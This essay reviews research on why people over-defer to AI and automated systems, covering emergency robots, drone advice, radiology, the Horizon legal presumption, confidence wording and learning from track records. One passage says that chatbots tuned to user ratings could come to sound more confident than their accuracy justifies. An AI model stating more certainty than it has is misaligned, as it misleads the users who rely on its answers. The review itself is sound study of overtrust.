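Only the first kind is directly about accuracy. Endorsement can make a system seem more accurate, since people assume a hospital tests what it buys. But a nurse may also use a system because everyone on the ward does. Likewise, a soldier can obey an order he thinks is mistaken.

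### When it is reasonable to defer

Accepting an answer one can't check is often sensible. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational beliefs*, argues that people can be justified in believing the output of a reliable algorithm even if nobody fully understands how the algorithm works. A driver who sees a traffic jam on Google Maps has good reason to take another road. Grindrod doesn't think people are similarly justified in believing a dating site's result that two people are well matched. One difference is that drivers soon find out whether the map was right.

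*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. That may be true, but a driver can still have good reason to follow a map if it is right more often than she would be on her own.

How far people should defer to AI is a harder question. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should treat an AI's output as one more piece of evidence and weigh it with everything else they know. The opposing view is that an authority's answer should replace one's own reasons.

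The two views come apart when the person and the system disagree. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a doctor does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the system is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

When a doctor and an AI system disagree, a doctor who simply adopts the system's answer will be 90% confident in it. A doctor who weighs it against her own reasons will still follow the system, but with 79% confidence. If the case is unusually clear and she is 95% sure of her own answer, the system has a 32% chance of being right, and she should overrule it. People who defer without weighing can therefore be expected to follow a system as readily when they are sure of themselves as when they are not.

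### A robot in a smoke-filled building

The best-known evidence that people treat machines as authorities is a mock fire staged by Paul Robinette and his colleagues at Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how volunteers followed a machine labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey. On the way, the robot led some of them into the wrong room and drove around in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. Outside the conference room, the robot pointed toward an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through.

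All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it make mistakes. Another 16 took part in smaller follow-up studies. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

Members of the team have attributed this behavior to different beliefs. Alan Wagner said that people seem to think robots "would never make mistakes or have any kind of fault", which is a belief in infallibility. Ayanna Howard, writing years later in MIT Sloan Management Review's *In AI We Trust — Too Much?*, said people over-trust technology because they believe "it works most of the time". Either belief would explain why people followed the robot.

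The researchers also suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the team raised other possibilities. Participants may have sensed that they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The experimenters had asked them to follow it, so they may have been deferring to the university.

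The experiment had no human guide for comparison. Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, asked how the robot would have compared with a man in a hazmat suit, a woman in a business suit or a panicky student. If people had followed the student just as readily, the robot's authority would explain very little about why they followed it.

### Random advice about whether to kill

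In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants control a simulated armed drone in a task where errors could be measured. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike beforehand.

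The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. It couldn't process the images at all, and it disagreed with half of each participant's first answers regardless of whether they were correct.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 people online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
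| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Confidence before changing an answer (0–100) | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Confidence after changing it | 48.4 | 54.0 |

Participants' first answers were mostly right, so a robot that disagreed at random was mostly wrong when it disagreed. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct, so they had no direct way to tell that the robot's disagreements were mostly wrong.

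The participants did not treat the robot as infallible. If they had, those who switched to its answer should have become nearly certain, but they ended up about as unsure as before. Participants also weighed the robot's opinion against their own. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out more confident (about 66 in both experiments), and participants were less likely to abandon a correct answer.

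The participants showed little sign of feeling under orders either. In Experiment 2, some dealt with a humanlike robot that argued back, while others saw only a machine's verdict in a text box. The robot group changed 67.9% of their answers after a disagreement, and the text-box group changed 65.1%. If people had been giving in to social pressure, the text box should have had much less influence.

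A better explanation is that people thought the robot knew more than they did. People who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more often. In Experiment 2, participants rated the robot's ability to do the task at 3.78 on average and their own at 2.85, on a scale where 3 meant "fair", 4 "good" and 5 "perfect". Someone who believes the robot is better at the task has a sensible reason to switch when in doubt, although nothing the robot had done justified that belief. In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), Holbrook suggests that people see AI do something amazing in one field and assume it will be amazing in another.

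Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people switched at least partly because they trusted the robot's competence, and they contrast this with "deference to authority". By authority they mean something closer to command, so their conclusion is compatible with deference to superior knowledge. However, their evidence is a correlation, and people rated the robot after the task, so some may have called it intelligent to justify having listened to it.

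### Would they have listened to a person?

Every adviser in the drone experiments was a machine. An unsure person may reconsider when *anyone* disagrees, in which case the results would be weak evidence that people defer to AI in particular.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human advisers. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a war. When the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot (49%) changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human (48%).

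The groups were small enough that the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so agreeing with the robot doesn't show that a cadet thought it was accurate. Several cadets said they did not trust a computer's morals. Even in this military setting, cadets rarely said they were following the adviser's orders when they explained their choice. Such statements never exceeded 8% of responses and were about as common with a human adviser as with a robot.

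The closest comparison for a question with a right answer comes from medicine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays each. Every X-ray came with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

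Wrong advice made both radiologists and other physicians much less accurate, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but their diagnoses did not reliably differ. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Some might have made the same mistakes unaided, since nobody did the task without advice and several cases involved things that doctors often miss.

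So doctors can follow bad advice without thinking that machines are special. But the experiment doesn't rule out deference to authority, because an experienced radiologist is an authority too. A test for deference would need a third label with little authority, such as a medical student. In the simulated X-ray task described earlier, people trusted a human novice less than the AI or the expert.

### Does expertise protect people?

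If people defer to a system because they think it knows more than they do, experts should defer less. But an institution's endorsement should influence senior and junior doctors about equally.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues fits the first prediction, with a complication. According to Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into one of the standard categories for suspected cancer. They also saw a category supposedly suggested by a new AI system, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

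| Readers | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Moderate experience hardly helped, and even very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the comparison is with correct suggestions, which may have helped. Sánchez also notes that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care was at stake.

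The very experienced readers may have done better because they had a lower opinion of the AI and so deferred to it less, or because they could more easily tell when a particular suggestion was wrong. Asking each reader beforehand how accurate they expected the AI and themselves to be would help distinguish these explanations.

In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These were omission errors. The readers may have considered the AI more knowledgeable and taken the lack of a prompt to mean there was no cancer, or they may have searched less carefully because the AI was also checking the images.

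Doctors can also defer too little. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with access and 74% without. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians would presumably have done much better if they had copied its answers. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

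### AI literacy

There is little direct evidence on whether people who know less about AI defer to it more. Learning about AI could reduce deference by teaching someone that language models invent things, or increase it by teaching them that these models outperform doctors on some tests.

In the trial that comes closest to testing this, Sánchez reports, Qazi and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six written cases with optional advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who saw the unmodified advice.

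Training therefore did not make them immune. It may still have helped, because without untrained physicians there is no way to know how much worse they would have done. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to training or no training, and then to sound or faulty advice:

benefit of training = loss from faulty advice without training − loss from faulty advice with training

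If faulty advice lowered untrained physicians' scores by 25 points and trained physicians' scores by 15, the training would have prevented 10 points of that loss. Skitka's flight simulator experiment compared trained and untrained students in this way, and those who had learned about automation errors followed fewer wrong instructions. But their training covered a specific kind of mistake, so it was narrower than AI literacy.

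### When an institution vouches for the computer

Few people who rely on a system at work have tested it themselves, and they assume that somebody else has. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they were poorly placed to notice how often the model was wrong. A doctor who took its wide adoption as a sign of quality would have been reasoning sensibly from the false premise that someone had independently evaluated it first.

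Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In the foreword to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the minister Sarah Sackman sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not. Before 2000, prosecutors who wanted to use a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement in 1997. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had argued for the change.

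A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. But sub-postmasters had little chance of finding such evidence about Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office controlled. Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number convicted between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900, higher than the 736 prosecutions mentioned earlier. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

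How much the presumption contributed is open to dispute. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in a case involving a sub-postmaster. It could still have mattered, because prosecutors who don't have to prove that a computer works have no need to mention it. But juries may also have convicted because they trusted the Post Office, or because the defendants couldn't explain the missing money.

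The presumption that computer evidence is reliable was still in force in March 2026. In a House of Lords debate that month, a peer complained that the position "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating such evidence as reliable, and pressed the government to pursue the matter through the rules of court procedure (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The government had asked for evidence on possible reforms in January 2025. It proposed that the reforms cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyzer readings.

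A judge can apply the presumption without believing that computers are infallible, because it only determines which side has to prove what. The presumption is about whether a computer was working properly. For a simple accounting program, that is nearly the same as whether its figures are right, but a language model may be working exactly as its makers built it when it invents a court case.

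## Do fluent, fast and confident answers create the belief?

People who can't judge an answer by its content may judge it by its delivery. A colleague who immediately says "definitely" seems surer than one who pauses and says "I think so", and listeners tend to assume the surer one is right.

Trusting confident speakers is a fair rule among people, because being confidently wrong has consequences. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes how speakers use emphatic wording to persuade and hedges to be polite, and notes that emphatic speakers face more scrutiny if they turn out to be wrong. Good prose also used to take effort. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that readers treat text that is easy to take in as more likely to be true, and that they still do so now that AI can produce fluent text with almost no effort.

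A chatbot that answers every question within seconds and in the same assured tone removes these signals. Its answer about an invented court case reads like its answer about the capital of France. Such answers usually combine four cues, so experimenters have to vary one while holding the others fixed.

| Cue | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Write the same claims smoothly or clumsily |
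| Length | Give the same answer, with the same certainty, in more or fewer words |
| Speed | Show an identical answer after a shorter or longer wait |
| Stated certainty | Open the same answer with "I am sure" or "I am not sure" |

### Measuring the gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. Without seeing the model's probabilities, they estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

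The researchers then calculated two things. Calibration error is the typical distance between confidence and accuracy. To find it, they grouped answers by how confident people were and averaged over the groups:

calibration error = sum of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose someone gives half of the answers a 90% chance of being correct, and 60% of those are correct. She gives the other half a 50% chance, and 50% of those are correct. Her calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 percentage points.

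Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 50%. Discrimination was 75 to 78% for the models' own probabilities and 59 or 60% for people's estimates. People's calibration error was also much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy.

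Someone can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers. If she puts 60% confidence in every answer from a system that is right 60% of the time, she doesn't overtrust it, but she can't tell which answers to check.

The amount of overtrust in this experiment is a poor guide to everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the range of model confidence evenly, so the three models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Participants used to asking chatbots easier questions could have had a sensible opinion of them and still overestimated these answers. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are also old. Participants' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to dismiss, because the models' own probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful and the explanations barely conveyed it.

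### Stated certainty

In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each less certain opening lowered their confidence in the answer, for all three models. Different people saw the same question with different openings, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the result. But when Steyvers and colleagues told a model to sound unsure, it often added reasons for doubt as well, so the longer explanations differed in more than their openings.

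Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, better isolated the effect of wording. They showed bilingual people hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the beginning of an AI's reply (for example, "I think it's"), so participants had no answer to judge. Participants then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer, and they relied on the AI less when its reply began with a hedge.

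Rathi and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people rely even more on answers that express no level of certainty than on emphatic ones. Chatbots rarely mention how sure they are unless asked, so people already rely on their ordinary answers as they would on confident ones.

Emphatic wording was not a reliable sign of accuracy. Across five languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's most certain-sounding answers were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two smaller models. These were 2024 models, so the error rates are out of date.

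In a setting closer to ordinary use, stated confidence had a small effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, such as one that recommended watering the snake plant every day. People who saw an indication that the chatbot's confidence was high rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw that it was low. The difference between correct and wrong answers was the same, 3.77 against 3.62.

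A chatbot's stated confidence may affect checking more than these ratings suggest. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight chatbot users about what "confidence" meant to them. Some thought it meant the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought a very confident chatbot must already have verified its answer, and added, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who reads the label that way has a reason to skip checking, whatever she thinks of AI in general.

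### Length

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations in their second experiment. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But they were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with discrimination of 54% for long explanations and 57% for none.

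Comparing long and short explanations is the better test of length, because both gave reasons. It is imperfect because longer explanations usually contain more content as well as more words. But if the extra content had helped these readers, they should have been better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

People may also overlook what a long answer leaves out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a camping trip, with optional GPT-4 advice from which the researchers had removed one key step. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended not to notice the missing step, which is an omission error. In a second study, with 300 participants, those randomly assigned to receive advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves. Neither study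 varied the length of the advice, so its detail is only a plausible reason for these results.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

A confidence label should help if it is high for correct advice and low for wrong advice, and do harm if the reverse is true. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, saw advice from a simulated AI that was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and then gave a final answer. The advice was correct for ten of the puzzles. The label matched the advice's accuracy on eight puzzles, was misleading on seven, and was "moderately confident" on the other five.

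People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the label fitted and by only 2 points on those where it misled them. Fregosi and colleagues report the two kinds of mistake as odds ratios, which correspond roughly to these percentages:

| Stated confidence | Right at first, then switched to wrong advice | Wrong at first, then rejected correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 35% |
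| Medium | 7% | 60% |
| Low | 12% | 85% |

High-confidence advice made people more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Expressing low confidence did more harm, because people who needed the advice mostly ignored it.

The confidence labels may not fully explain how often people followed the advice. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so each combination of label and advice was tested on only a handful of puzzles. If the wrong answers labeled high confidence happened to be tempting, people would have chosen them more often even without the label. People followed wrong advice less often when it was labeled medium confidence than when it was labeled low, which suggests that the puzzles mattered, because stated confidence alone should have had the opposite effect. Assigning labels to puzzles at random for each person would separate the effect of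 the labels from that of the puzzles.

### Does a precise number carry more weight?

A figure such as "87%" sounds more like a measurement than "probably" does. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, suggest that such a figure can look precise and authoritative even to people who know that the tool makes mistakes. They asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese student paper about online education. Each teacher also saw a report from a fictitious AI detector, which put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. For half of the teachers, the report also highlighted four ordinary, formulaic sentences in red and advised reviewing them.

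| AI content in the report | Highlighting | Average mark (out of 100) | Language rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | No | 73.3 | 5.73 |
| 7% | Yes | 71.9 | 5.19 |
| 87% | No | 60.6 | 4.05 |
| 87% | Yes | 51.6 | 2.89 |

Teachers gave the paper about 13 fewer marks with the higher figure when there was no highlighting, and about 20 fewer when there was. They might reasonably have suspected cheating, but they also thought the identical sentences were less well written.

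This is strong evidence that an automated verdict can change how people see the work they are judging, but it doesn't test the effect of precision, because 7% and 87% are equally precise and the two reports made opposite claims. A test of precision would compare "87%" with "almost 90%" or "very high". The percentage also described the paper's content, not how sure the detector was, so the teachers were reacting more to what the report said than to a confident tone.

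More direct tests give little support to the idea that precise numbers increase trust. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, some people saw a chatbot's confidence as "high" or "low" and others saw it as 85% or 30%. Those who saw percentages trusted the chatbot slightly less on average, although most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages because these seemed more exact. But the averages combine high and low confidence, and "30%" may sound worse than "low". *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers, compared estimates with different amounts of detail, including some given as ranges, and found no significant differences in trust.

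### Speed

Fast answers do not seem to make a chatbot more believable in research that varied speed separately from the other cues. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a coworker. Its replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11), and as less useful than those who waited 9 seconds. Trust in the information did not differ reliably between the groups.

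Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, so a quick answer from a chatbot may suggest that it hasn't thought hard enough. A quick answer from a person can instead suggest that they know the answer, which is presumably why Colombatto and Fleming gave their robot and their human the same response times.

The effect of response speed appears to depend on the medium. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), slower replies made virtual characters seem less competent, perhaps because a long silence is more awkward in a conversation with a character than in a text box. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) varied how fast text appeared. People thought the writing was best at a moderate speed of 600 words per minute, slightly faster than most people read.

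None of this tests perceived accuracy. A slogan can't be correct or incorrect, and people may react differently to the speed of a factual answer. Speed could also make people check answers less without changing their beliefs, because looking something up feels slow compared with getting an answer in two seconds.

### Fluency

Fluency is the cue that commentators mention most, and it is the hardest to isolate. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) gives the example of a manager who writes emails in Hebrew, has a language model translate them into Thai, and sends them unchecked because the fluent result makes checking seem almost unnecessary. But a manager who can't read Thai can't tell whether the translation is fluent. The difficulty of finding someone to check it would explain his behavior better.

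*Beyond "Made with AI"* tested 81 people and found that they did not reliably distinguish fluent false text from true text. On average, they rated the false text slightly higher (6.28 against 5.78). The fluency may have persuaded them, or they may not have known the facts. To separate these explanations, an experiment would also need to test a clumsily written version of the same false text.

Other experiments changed fluency along with something else. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed texts through a long chain of AI systems, each working from the previous one's version. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, but their intended actions did not change to match. Hedged texts had become more assertive, which could explain part of the gain in credibility. Texts that were already assertive also gained credibility, which suggests that polish helped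 too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation with a chatbot persuaded people much more than a bare hint that "the correct answer is" a given option. A conversation adds fluency, length, arguments and a chance to ask questions, any of which could be responsible.

### How certain should a chatbot sound?

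The obvious remedy is to match the wording to the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses from their second experiment whose wording happened to match it. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both improved.

People also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but they were right no more often when the wording fitted. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who can't look it up or ask anyone else.

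Expressing doubt also leads people to reject correct answers, and the cost depends on where the doubt appears. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, and people accept 90% of its plain answers but only 60% of its hedged ones:

| Answers that contain a hedge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 81 |
| All 100 | 6 | 54 |
| 20, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones | 6.6 | 77.4 |

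Hedging every answer, much as a general disclaimer does, prevents three errors but leads people to reject 27 correct answers. Selective hedging prevents almost as many errors and leads people to reject fewer than four correct answers. People who look up whatever they reject lose only some time, but those who fall back on a worse guess lose the correct answer.

People may also stop heeding hedges if they see them constantly. Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese, where speakers routinely hedge more, than in English.

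A model can hedge selectively only if its wording follows its confidence, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which the wording did not reliably do so. Telling a chatbot to sound less sure is therefore not enough, because the hedges could be misplaced, as some of the labels were in the puzzle experiment.

Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer confident wording. Participants in that experiment rated highly confident advice as more useful than slightly confident advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that adjusts its chatbot according to users' ratings could easily make it sound more confident than it should.

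One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted a chatbot to mark the specific passages that needed checking. But Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study that highlighted the uncertain parts of a model's output. People in that study relied less on wrong answers, but they also rejected more of the correct ones.

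## Does a run of correct answers teach people to stop doubting?

Frequent users of a system can judge it by its record as well as by how its answers sound. The Washington lawyer who ignored a research tool's warning to check its citations had never had a problem with the tool before. If people learn from experience how accurate they think a system is, a long run of good answers could bring even someone who began with doubts close to believing it is infallible.

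Much of this learning is reasonable. Someone who has seen a system get 200 answers right and none wrong has better grounds for accepting the next one than someone who has never used it. Suppose a new user has no idea how accurate a system is and considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If *m* of the first *n* answers are correct, the chance that the next one is correct is

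(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Before the first answer, this gives 1/2. After 9 correct answers out of 10, it gives 10/12, or 83%, and after 30 out of 30, it gives 31/32, or 97%.

The estimate never reaches 100%, and 30 correct answers in a row are weaker evidence than they may seem. A system that is wrong 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance of producing such a run (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04), so the run only just counts against an error rate that high. For the same user, the chance that the next 100 answers are all correct is 31/131, or about 24%, which is far too low to conclude that the system is always right.

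Most people start with some idea of how good a system is. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a more general rule for people who have heard how accurate an assistant is:

perceived accuracy = (κ × stated accuracy + *m*) / (κ + *n*)

Here κ is the weight the listener gives the statement, measured in answers. The uniform prior is the case where κ is 2 and the starting accuracy is 50%. Someone who hears that an assistant is right 80% of the time, and gives this the weight of 20 answers, will put its accuracy at (16 + 30)/50, or 92%, after 30 correct answers. By this rule, even people who believe a warning will be influenced by it less as they see more answers without errors. Trattner has explored the theory only in simulations, which can't show that people learn this way.

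### Answers that nobody checks

Both rules assume that people know which answers were correct. In the setting Trattner describes, an explanation after every answer shows whether the assistant was right. Chatbot users often find out only if they check.

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and someone uses it for 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. She checks 100 answers chosen at random, which include about 5 wrong ones, and she notices 4 of them. If she counts every unchecked answer as right, she will think the system got 996 out of 1,000 right, or 99.6%. If she counts only the answers she checked, she will get 96 out of 100, or 96%, which is one point too high because she missed an error.

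When people count unchecked answers as right,

apparent accuracy = 1 − (error rate × share of answers checked × share of checked errors noticed)

The same habits of checking give these results for better and worse systems:

| True accuracy | Errors noticed in 1,000 answers | Apparent accuracy, counting unchecked answers as right | Apparent accuracy, counting only checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
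| 99% | About 1 | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 4 | 99.6% | 96% |
| 80% | 16 | 98.4% | 84% |

A system that is wrong one time in five would still seem more than 98% accurate. This overestimate can also reinforce itself. If the user takes 99.6% as a reason to check only one answer in twenty, the system will seem 99.8% accurate. Trattner suggests that people who have an always-correct assistant may get less practice at judging claims themselves, which could also reduce the share of errors they notice.

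Counting only checked answers can also make a system look worse than it is. Someone who checks only the answers that look suspicious will probably find a higher share of errors than the system makes overall.

People should find it easiest to learn how reliable a system is when its errors are obvious. If a coding assistant writes a program that won't run, the user sees the mistake right away, but an invented court case may go unnoticed until a judge looks it up. Many people probably assume an answer was correct if it caused no trouble. But most experiments on a system's record let participants see when it was wrong, so they can't show whether people make this assumption.

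### Early and late failures in older automation

Complacency is more likely when automation is highly reliable, according to research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. In one experiment, people caught more of the automation's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. We would expect this if people learn from a system's record, whether or not they overtrust it.

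The timing of a failure provides a more specific test. Under the uniform-prior rule, an error after 5 correct answers lowers the estimate from 86% to 75%, while an error after 30 lowers it only from 97% to 94%. An early error should therefore lower the estimate more at first. But the rule depends only on how many answers were right and wrong, so two people who have seen the same number of each should end up with the same estimate, regardless of when the errors occurred.

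Earlier studies disagreed about whether early or late failures hurt trust more. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) attribute the disagreement to how those studies measured trust. One used a questionnaire after the session, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds. Another added up ratings made during the session, so a late failure could lower fewer of them.

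Ebinger and colleagues instead asked 40 people about their trust repeatedly as they rode in a driving simulator. Participants could watch YouTube while the automation drove. On one drive it twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, early for half of them and late for the other half. Trust fell by an average of 31% after the early failure and 35% after the late one, but the difference was not reliable. In the early-failure group, trust recovered over the rest of the drive. This group also watched the road more when the car swerved, but soon watched it about as much as before.

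With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of ten points or more. The early failure wasn't very early either, because everyone had already completed two drives, including one in heavy rain when the car drifted toward the lane markings. The researchers told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation, but the earlier drives may still have influenced them.

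Trust doesn't always follow a system's record closely. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it. Trust then declined in both groups and did not follow later changes in reliability, even though participants received immediate feedback on their own performance.

People who don't know a subject can easily miss a wrong answer. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes an experiment in which an intelligent system made its mistakes either early or late. First impressions affected trust only among people with background knowledge. Of the 28 knowledgeable people who saw the system do well first, 21 said that their trust had started high and then fallen. Those who saw it do badly first began with less trust, which stayed fairly low. The order may not have mattered to novices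 because they didn't notice which answers were wrong.

### Errors by AI systems

In experiments with AI, people also respond to its record, though often less than the evidence warrants. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where a success would earn them $0.50. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This gave participants a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

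The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Under the uniform-prior rule, the tool's chance of success is 83% after one error in ten and 50% after five, so those bids should have differed by about 17 cents. They differed by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write the instructions themselves, so doubts about their own ability may have lowered the bids in every group. Everyone also saw at least one error, so the experiment doesn't show what people conclude from a faultless run.

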